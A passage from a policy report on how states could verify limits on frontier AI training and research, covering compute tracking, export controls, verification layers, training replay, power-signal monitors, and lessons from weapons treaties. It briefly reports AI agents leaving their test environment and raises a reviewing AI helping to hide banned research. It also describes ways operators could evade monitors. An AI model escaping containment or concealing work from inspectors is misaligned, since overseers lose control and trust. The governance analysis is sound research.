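The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. A regulator with these figures could tell that all five companies are capable of very large training runs, but not which of them had a new internal model or how many unsupervised agents were running. Before the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, a regulator could not have learned from a complete inventory of OpenAI's chips that the company's agents were leaving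 their test environment.

Finding better algorithms is the hardest activity to govern through chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's 2025 study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of them. Most people don't have that much computing power at home, but the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents could be divided into about 2.5 million groups of eight. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

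The case for compute controls weakens over time if researchers keep finding better algorithms on small clusters, because anyone who gets hold of those algorithms can train a more capable model under the same compute limit. For this reason, Scher argues that a lasting halt to AI progress would need restrictions on research as well as on chips. Research restrictions would be far harder for governments to enforce, and many people would object to them, since they could mean criminal penalties for publishing or even testing an idea.

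Half of the innovations Barnett examined are still above that line, and a new method also has to work at scale. Engineers report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret group with eight chips might therefore collect many promising ideas without knowing which would work at scale. To find out, it would have to use more chips and take a greater risk of exposure.

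That constraint barely limits a large developer, which can run small experiments in a declared data centre. Eight chips are a negligible share of a million. To govern that research, a regulator would need some information about what the chips are computing, from inspectors, company records or purpose-built devices.

### Who would have to give permission

Just Security proposes that governments license training runs above a threshold and require a serious risk assessment before developers can access frontier compute. Licensing would let a regulator act before training begins, because a developer would need permission to start and a cloud company could refuse to supply an unlicensed run.

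The same article also recommends a power to pause a dangerous model, but only when the developer wants to release it widely. It says this would avoid interfering with training and testing. The power would not cover a model that a company trained, kept and used itself, whereas a licence for training would. Licensing would still face a secrecy problem, because the regulator would have to judge a risk assessment that the developer wrote about a model that did not yet exist.

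Cloud companies could report large customers to the regulator, which would give it a source of information other than the developer. This works best for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power from other companies. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips, so a report on it would not come from an independent source.

### What export controls have achieved

American export controls on China are the largest existing attempt to govern AI through chips. They aim to preserve an American lead and do not set a safety standard, but they provide evidence about how far such rules can reach.

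Export controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China will supply to it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But the gap in usable memory is set to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories expand production.

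Controls on finished chips have leaked more. Grunewald and Fist, whose research Epoch cites, estimated with considerable uncertainty that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Later reports described shipments worth billions of dollars. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China and doubts they could come close to closing the gap with the big American companies. For a treaty, though, it matters more how the smuggled chips compare with the threshold than with American companies. A tenth of those 100,000 chips would fill a site near the limit of what satellites can detect.

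Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips without importing them. The United States has required licences for exports to Chinese-owned companies abroad since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, and officials issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied. But a data centre in Malaysia may be Malaysian-owned even if its main customer is Chinese.

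A new American rule is meant to stop companies using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments of chips, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this second requirement, but exporters must report sales to them.

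To follow the rule, the seller of a chip has to know who will use it, how much they will use it, and who ultimately owns the user. Regulators can't learn any of this from satellite images or markings on the chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use compute unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers. So chip controls, which began as a way to avoid relying on companies' word, end up relying on the word of cloud providers. A cloud provider has less reason than the developer to protect the developer's secrets, but it still has a reason to avoid losing a good customer.

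The United States has also loosened its controls. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began judging applications case by case, as set out in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million exported H200s would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until at least 2028. One government could undo years of restriction within months, and the other members of an agreement would have no vote on the decision.

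### Horinger, seen from above

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what outsiders can learn about a site when its country has no duty to disclose anything. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of three groups of nearly identical buildings. One group had few cooling towers, so they judged it unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. In the others, they found water vapour above a tower and coloured traces around the fans, a sign that the fans were turning.

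They estimated from the cooling capacity and Huawei's chip sales that the site had about 113,000 working AI chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. They put the central estimate at about 7% of Colossus 2. It is nearer 5% using Epoch's later figure for Colossus 2, which has kept growing.

Even a small fraction of the compute in the world's largest data centre can be a lot. On the assumptions used above, 81,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days if Huawei or a customer used them all for one run. The lowest estimate, 36,000, would get there in under twelve weeks. Huawei's chips may be less efficient in practice than their specifications suggest, and the campus probably serves many users, so such a run may never have taken place, and the images cannot show whether it has.

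Data centres give early warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first clearing of land to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. A foreign government watching the site would have had twenty months to ask what it was for, although it would have had no right to an answer.

The United States could not now switch the site off either, because it runs on Huawei's own chips. China is likely to have more such sites soon. DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia too, and reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch's projection for a new building at Horinger implies that each of these chips has about half the capacity of an H100, so DeepSeek's cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is today. American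 officials could watch the construction, but they would need China's agreement to limit what DeepSeek trained there.

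## Could rival states verify limits on each other's AI development?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is holding back too. Suppose China agreed to limit what DeepSeek trained in Inner Mongolia, and the United States accepted the same limit for its own companies. If the American companies complied while DeepSeek secretly exceeded the limit, the United States could lose its lead and would still face the dangers that had prompted it to sign. China would have the same worry about OpenAI and Anthropic.

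Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit some research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is a key part of the draft because the parties would not trust each other. Official diplomacy has far smaller aims. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the two governments were exploring a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Each side would still depend on what the other chose to report.

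### Declared and undeclared activity

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out how states might check compliance with a treaty on AI. It concentrates on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. Each country would declare its large data centres and what they do, and inspectors would then have to establish four things, which the paper calls subgoals.

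- Subgoal 1A: the declared work happened as described. If a developer declares a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run did not really use twice that.
- Subgoal 1B: the declared work follows the rules. For example, the model passed a compulsory test for dangerous abilities.
- Subgoal 2A: the declared data centres do no other large-scale work. Chips that supposedly answer customers' questions are not training a second model.
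- Subgoal 2B: no large data centre, or large collection of scattered chips, is missing from the declaration.

Ruling out a hidden data centre is harder than checking a declared training run, because inspectors would have to search a whole country, and finding nothing would not prove that none exists. For a declared run, they have a record to test and a developer who must answer questions about it.

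A government that wants to cheat can choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, the government would build the data centre. The treaty would then have about a 20% chance of catching a determined violator, however good the other checks were.

Treaty proposals pay less attention to the harder task of finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into types, fifteen for keeping monitored sites within the rules and only eight for finding hidden ones.

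### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of evidence, three that use hardware and three that depend on people. Each could in principle cover all four subgoals, though the hardware layers would also need chip tracking to deal with hidden sites.

| Layer | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code, models and data that do not match the declaration | Potentially everything on the chip, if the protections fail | Basic versions on sale; probably not secure against a state |
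| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Traffic that can include parts of a model | Designs and cost estimates |
| Analog sensors | Power use or other physical signals that do not fit the declared work | Patterns of activity, and possibly clues to a model's design | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that a willing employee knows about | Whatever the employee reports | Usable soon |
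| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Whatever staff let slip | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret programmes and false declarations | Whatever spies can obtain | Already in use |

Security features in chips would give inspectors the most information. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved software. Confidential Computing lets a chip run an agreed program on secret data and sign the result, so one government could test another's model without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of this technology to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

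A hostile government would be a much harder test than a willing company. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost about $120 billion, based on Baker and colleagues' figures. American inspectors would also have to trust Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's.

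Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they sit outside the chip. Both sides could agree on a simple, open design, fit the devices to existing machines and take random samples apart to look for tampering. The most precise checks might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. The strongest network taps would also require changes to the hardware that connects the chips.

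The layers that depend on people need much less preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529 and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would do so is about 94%. With a team of 20, it is 18%. A government planning a breach would therefore keep the team small and choose its members for loyalty.

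Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation. Smaller countries could rely partly on the United States and China, each of which has a strong interest in catching the other's violations. But a government that learned of a violation from a spy might be unable to show its evidence without exposing the spy.

### Re-running training behind closed doors

Inspectors could check a declared training run by re-running small parts of it, without taking away a copy of the model. Baker and colleagues build on several earlier proposals for this kind of check.

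1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, along with the code and data that produced the changes since the last copy. The work between two copies is one segment. The developer computes a hash of each record and gives it to the inspectors. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record, but does not reveal what the record contains.
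2. After the run, the inspectors pick segments at random. The developer could not have known which ones they would choose, and can't rewrite those records now without changing the hashes.
3. The developer brings the chosen records to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers in a guarded room. The inspectors supply and secure the computers, so they can trust the results. The developer's side controls the cables, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so it can trust that its secrets stay inside.
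4. The computers check the hashes, load the weights from the start of each segment and repeat the training. If the new weights closely match the developer's saved copy, the segment passes. Only the verdict leaves the room.

The new weights may not match exactly, because AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit. The developer might also fake records of training that never happened but would still pass. Baker and colleagues suggest further tests to catch this, but some of them do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates this kind of replay as needing research and development.

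Inspectors don't have to repeat much of the run. If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and they check *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If 5% of a run's segments are false and 60 segments are sampled at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. That chance is almost the same whether the run has 10,000 segments or a million. Repeating 60 of 10,000 equal segments would take 0.6% of the original compute. At the same efficiency, a trusted cluster with one hundredth of the developer's chips could finish in 60% of the time the original run took.

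Detecting smaller lies requires many more samples. If only 0.1% of the segments were false, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 6% chance of finding a false one. They would need to check 3,200 for a 96% chance. They would therefore have to decide the smallest breach that matters before deciding how many segments to check.

This method cannot reveal an undeclared training run, because inspectors sample only from the declared record. If DeepSeek trained one model openly and another in secret, every segment sampled from the open run could pass, whether inspectors checked 60 or 60,000. Taking more samples therefore helps with subgoal 1A but not with 2A or 2B.

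### Finding undeclared work at a known site

Inspectors could look for a secret run at a declared data centre by comparing the total declared work with what the chips were capable of. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. If the declared work explains nearly all the power use and chip time, little is left for anything else.

Even small accounting errors matter at the largest sites. If inspectors could not account for 1% of the computing capacity at Colossus 2, the missing capacity would equal 14,750 H100s. At 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, those chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, more than the EU's threshold for a risky model. Accounting with this margin of error could still support a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, at least over a few months, but not one of 10²⁴.

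In 2026, researchers tested several ways of recognising hidden training. One, from Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), uses readings that chips already produce, such as power and temperature, so it adds no work for the chip. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings, and could replay old ones while the chip did something else.

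Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and trained a program to recognise from the readings whether the chip was training an AI model, answering prompts or doing non-AI work. The program was 97% accurate, even for AI models it had not seen before. Some attempts to disguise training made it harder to recognise, but every disguise they measured slowed the training by more than a quarter.

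*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned the electrical pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. Inspectors therefore did not have to know what forbidden work looked like or predict how an operator might try to hide it. In a continuous test, the monitor caught all 188 hidden training sessions, typically within about three seconds.

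The monitor relied on a recording of permitted work, so if an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made that recording, the monitor could later miss training. It also gave one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. That rate seems tolerable for one chip, but 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might reduce the number by combining signals from many chips, though nobody has yet shown that this works in an operating data centre.

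Under most treaties, inspectors would also need to do more than recognise training. If a treaty allows training up to a limit, they need to know how large each run is and which model it produces. Baker and colleagues therefore treat this kind of classification as a supplement to other checks. It would be more useful at a site where the operator had promised to do no training at all.

Network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and compute hashes of everything that entered or left. Inspectors could later demand the data behind a random selection of hashes. Optical splitters would let the host see exactly what the device sent to the inspectors, so the two sides would not need to trust the same processor.

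Cankaya and colleagues have not built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Their design would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building through the cables, but would not directly stop the work. Inspectors would still have to watch the building for other connections, and a hidden site would have no device.

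In November 2026, authors from the United States, China and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which groups the options into human oversight, technical proof and controls on infrastructure. The paper concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing with governments and companies. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for pacing frontier AI. Amodo hosted the chips in both of the external-probe tests and could benefit if governments pay for more tests.

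### How much several layers add

Imperfect checks are much stronger together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each detect half of all breaches, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss a breach is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they detect 87.5%.

If all three layers miss the same breaches, together they detect only 50%, no better than one layer. A more realistic case lies between this and full independence. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the violator has found a weakness that defeats all three layers, and that otherwise they work independently. The combined chance of detection is then 80% of 87.5%, or 70%.

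Several layers of verification could share a weakness. A small, loyal team would reveal little to whistleblower programmes, interviewers or spies. Network taps and sensors might depend on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data, so a flaw in that cluster could undermine both. A government choosing layers should therefore care less about how many it has than about whether one trick could defeat several.

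One layer of verification can also make another harder to evade. To defeat the security features in chips, a state might need engineers to find a flaw, alter a design or tamper with machines, and any of those engineers could reveal the scheme. Baker and colleagues think a treaty could provide meaningful assurance by combining the human layers with devices as the devices mature. But layers work together only if they cover the same kind of breach. Sensors at declared sites, however good, would not detect a secret site, so finding one would depend on chip tracking and the human layers.

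### When the treaty limits research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would restrict research as well as training. Many important experiments need only a few chips, so inspectors would have to look for activity far smaller than anything in the RAND plan.

In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, but did not settle which research a treaty should ban. Eight are meant to uncover secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that declare themselves, five monitor declared chips, and three aim to prevent the development or spread of dangerous models and methods. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, one would have world leaders publicly tell their officials that taking part in banned research is a serious offence, even under orders.

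Scher considers three kinds of violator. The most dangerous is a secret state project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would probably be the best way to find it. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. They could also offer asylum to an informant's family, since money is of little use to someone whose relatives are in danger.

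Established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek are easier to watch because inspectors know who they are, and Scher expects them to generally obey the law. AI tools could review their code and experiment records and report to inspectors only whether they found banned research. Inspectors would still need to know that a company had submitted all its code, and that the reviewing AI was competent and was not helping to hide banned research.

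Rogue academics and small groups are the third kind. Inspectors could not monitor everyone with a few suitable chips, but Scher expects such groups to progress slowly unless they find a completely new approach. Some might publish their results out of conviction, which would make them easier to find.

Inspectors might be able to limit the value of secret experiments without finding all of them, because a new training method still has to work on a large cluster. If the large clusters were supervised, inspectors could review the code for each major training run and reject methods that were new and relevant. That would make a small secret laboratory much less useful, but it would not stop a state that also had a large secret data centre.

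### When AI systems do the research

The need for skilled researchers limits secret AI projects. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to advancing frontier AI, and few of them have the rarest skills. A government that wanted a hundred such people for a secret programme would have to recruit them from somewhere, and their colleagues may notice when they leave.

AI systems remove much of that limit. Once a model can do the research alone, a secret project needs its weights and enough chips, but few or no expert recruits. Anyone holding the weights can copy them, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, so this change began before governments had agreed on what to verify.

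Automation also makes some monitoring easier to justify. Recording everything an AI agent writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a scientist, which would be a serious invasion of privacy. Inspectors could run filters over the agents' work on declared chips to look for banned experiments. The filters would miss work done on hidden chips, and running a capable model takes far fewer chips than training one.

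The threat of punishment may also become less effective. Scher informally guesses that a criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors would stay away. That could slow research dramatically while it depends on thousands of willing people, but if a dozen people can direct thousands of AI agents, only those dozen have to accept the risk of prison.

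For these reasons, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban. A treaty would be easier to verify if countries agree to it before AI can do most research. Any powerful research models that already exist when a treaty starts could remain useful to a secret project for years, even if nobody trains a better one.

### Objections to verification

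Much of the equipment for verifying limits on AI development is not ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that most of the methods they studied need years of research. They argue that giving inspectors access can often replace technology, because inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras without waiting for new devices.

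They also propose limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a very slow one to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text requires little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange updates. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every other method fails, inspectors could cut the power to a site and check that it stays off. That would be reliable, but it would also stop the site's lawful uses, so few governments would accept it except in an emergency.

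Human inspectors would increase the risk of espionage, because a foreign expert walking through a laboratory could learn much more than a sensor that reports only a pass or a fail would reveal. Security officials would therefore most dislike the two easiest answers to the first objection, more visits and more interviews.

A trusted cluster handles this conflict best. Sixty pass-or-fail verdicts contain at most 60 bits of information, less than eight letters of ordinary text, so they could not leak a large model's weights, which fill hundreds of gigabytes. The weights could still leak through a hidden transmitter, a bribed guard or a device with a secret function, and no one could make the thief give them back. Baker and colleagues want both sides to inspect the designs, watch the devices being made and limit what the devices can transmit. Even simple sensors need such precautions. Gargiulo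 and Kulp point to attacks in which researchers recovered details of AI models from physical signals.

Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. Baker and colleagues reply that they would limit checks to activities that use thousands of chips, which would spare most universities and home users. That is a good answer for a treaty on large training runs but not for a ban on research, because important experiments can use far fewer chips.

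Scher would rely on automatic reviews that send a case to human inspectors only when necessary. This would protect privacy better than having officials read everything, but people would still have to trust whoever set the rules. For example, a government could add dissidents' names to software introduced to find banned AI experiments. Scher accepts that some of the 28 methods may prove undesirable.

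Verification could also give too much power to whoever controls it. Some proposals would have chips refuse to run work that lacks a valid permit. The authority issuing permits could then shut down a rival country's AI even if that country had broken no rule. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting inspectors see permits without giving them a veto. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of a system for several parties to jointly authorise training runs, and no settled answer to what happens if one of them fails to respond. If every party had to approve, China or the United States could block the other's training runs simply by not responding.

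Even good equipment will produce unclear results. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and demand closer checks or a temporary pause only if doubts remain. A suspected country could use each step to stall. A treaty would need deadlines short enough to limit such delays, but a government that had done nothing wrong would resent having to pause work over a false alarm.

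Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to permanently stop any particular AI ability from spreading, because better chips and algorithms keep making violations easier. They see its main role as overseeing the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread widely. By that standard, a treaty that delayed a dangerous ability by two years could be worth having, provided governments used the time to prepare.

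## What do earlier regimes show about governing hidden activity?

No government has yet run a verification system for AI. The best evidence about how one might work comes from older treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on ozone-depleting chemicals. In each case, outsiders could not see some of the relevant activity.

### The nuclear programme that inspectors missed

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. At a declared site they work much as an accountant would:

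missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

If the answer is larger than measurement errors can explain, they investigate. But this sum cannot reveal material that a country never recorded.

Iraq took advantage of that before 1991. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* by Thorne (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons. Three months later it admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium and to three methods of enriching it, which means concentrating the part that can fuel a bomb.

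Inspectors got their first good clue at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory but which had equipment for a far larger power supply than such a factory would need. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs turned out to be magnets for enrichment. Guards kept the inspectors out of the military camp where the magnets had been taken, and when Iraq let them in three days later, the magnets were gone. The team arrived at the next camp unannounced. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment out through a back exit.

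Researchers now look for AI data centres partly by estimating their power use, so that part of the Iraqi case carries over well. The chase does not, because Iraq needed a hundred lorries to move its magnets, whereas a company could copy a model's weights to another country over a cable in less than three days.

The inspectors in Iraq also had powers that few countries would grant. A participant interviewed by PNNL, an American national laboratory, called them "dream conditions for verification", because they rested on a ceasefire resolution. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept terms written for a defeated country.

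The IAEA has always had the legal right to look for undeclared material, but its inspectors used to concentrate on declared sites. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By the end of 2024, 137 states had brought it into force alongside the basic agreement, while 47 had only the basic one, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Even with wider access, inspectors need years to rule out hidden work. By June 2026 the agency had drawn its "broader conclusion", that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, for 75 states. It was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

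### When a country refuses

Finding a problem has not always led to a solution. In 1993, after inspectors noticed inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration, the IAEA's board asked for access to two more sites. North Korea refused and the board reported it to the Security Council, but the country still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Iran, the current case, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked nine days after that. Inspectors withdrew, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten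 bombs if enriched further. The agency can no longer say how large the stockpile is or where it is.

The IAEA has used commercial satellite images to observe vehicles around a tunnel at Isfahan where Iran stored some of the uranium, but it cannot tell from the images what the vehicles carried. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks, and the agency still did not know exactly where it was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the quarter before the agency's board met in November 2026, inspectors reached only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

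Bombing is about the most severe consequence a country can face over its nuclear programme, and here it left inspectors knowing less than before. A government that bombed a rival's data centre would also know less about the rival's work afterwards. The strike would destroy chips, but copies of the model might survive elsewhere.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest inspection right of any of these treaties. Under *Article IX*, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspected country gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty but cannot refuse the inspection. The executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so.

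In almost thirty years, no country has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains why members held back even over Syria. They apparently thought a formal challenge carried too much political risk, and a failed inspection could have discredited the procedure.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of military strikes, after an attack with the nerve agent sarin. By the following year, inspectors had verified that its declared stockpile was destroyed. But according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026), President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons. The treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, investigated through special missions that needed the Syrian government's consent. Trapp notes that this arrangement left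 them open to accusations of bias, because no agreed rules governed how they worked. In April 2018, a week after another chemical attack, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead.

In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights for using poison gas, a mild penalty. They restored the rights in July 2026, after a new government had replaced Assad, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014.

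Routine inspections of the chemical industry have gone much better. Between 1997 and June 2014, the OPCW carried out over 5,500 inspections of all kinds and visited more than 2,000 of some 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. On these visits, inspectors cooperate with companies and check what they have declared without treating them as suspects. Trapp points out that chemicals are too varied for the strict accounting used with uranium, so inspectors rely on spot checks and judgements of risk.

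Chemical companies, like AI developers, had trade secrets to protect. They accepted inspection partly because the rules protect confidential information, and partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined. AI developers might accept foreign inspectors on similar terms, at least for checking declared work. Suspected secret work is harder to check, because a right to inspect anywhere has little value if every government is afraid to use it. An AI treaty might do better to schedule some short-notice inspections at random, so that nobody has to make an accusation.

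### A ban on biological weapons with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. It built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the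 breach in 1992.

Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, and for about fifteen years none of them exposed it in detail to the West. That would be very unlikely if each person had an independent chance of speaking out, but in a police state the same surveillance and fear affect everyone. Estimates of how likely staff are to expose a secret AI project should therefore be much lower under an authoritarian government than at a company in California.

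After Yeltsin's admission, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's sites. Russian inspectors toured Pfizer plants in 1994, which alarmed the American industry. The visits soon stalled, with Russia's military laboratories still closed to foreigners. This discouraging episode is the closest precedent for plans to send Chinese inspectors into OpenAI and American inspectors into DeepSeek.

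Governments spent six years negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, with declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that visits would not catch cheats, because a laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with the same equipment, and that they would expose companies' trade secrets and America's own defensive research. Supporters replied that even weak checks would make cheating harder and more expensive. All three American objections apply to AI. The same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model, companies' algorithms are very valuable, and the US government uses frontier models for national security.

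### How slowly secrets come out

In these cases, outsiders learned most about a hidden programme after a war, a defection or a change of government. South Africa, another example, built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and told the world in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute. Inspectors could then reconstruct what had happened because the government wanted them to.

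Learning of a weapons programme after ten or fifteen years is still useful, because the weapons may remain to be destroyed. But ChatGPT has existed for less than ten years, and an AI treaty that took that long to uncover secret projects would mostly find them too late to intervene.

### Why counting was enough for ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members have phased out about 99% of them, although regulators saw very little of the chemical companies' private research. They did not need to see it, because each country reports how much it makes and trades, and the limits apply to

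consumption = production + imports − exports.

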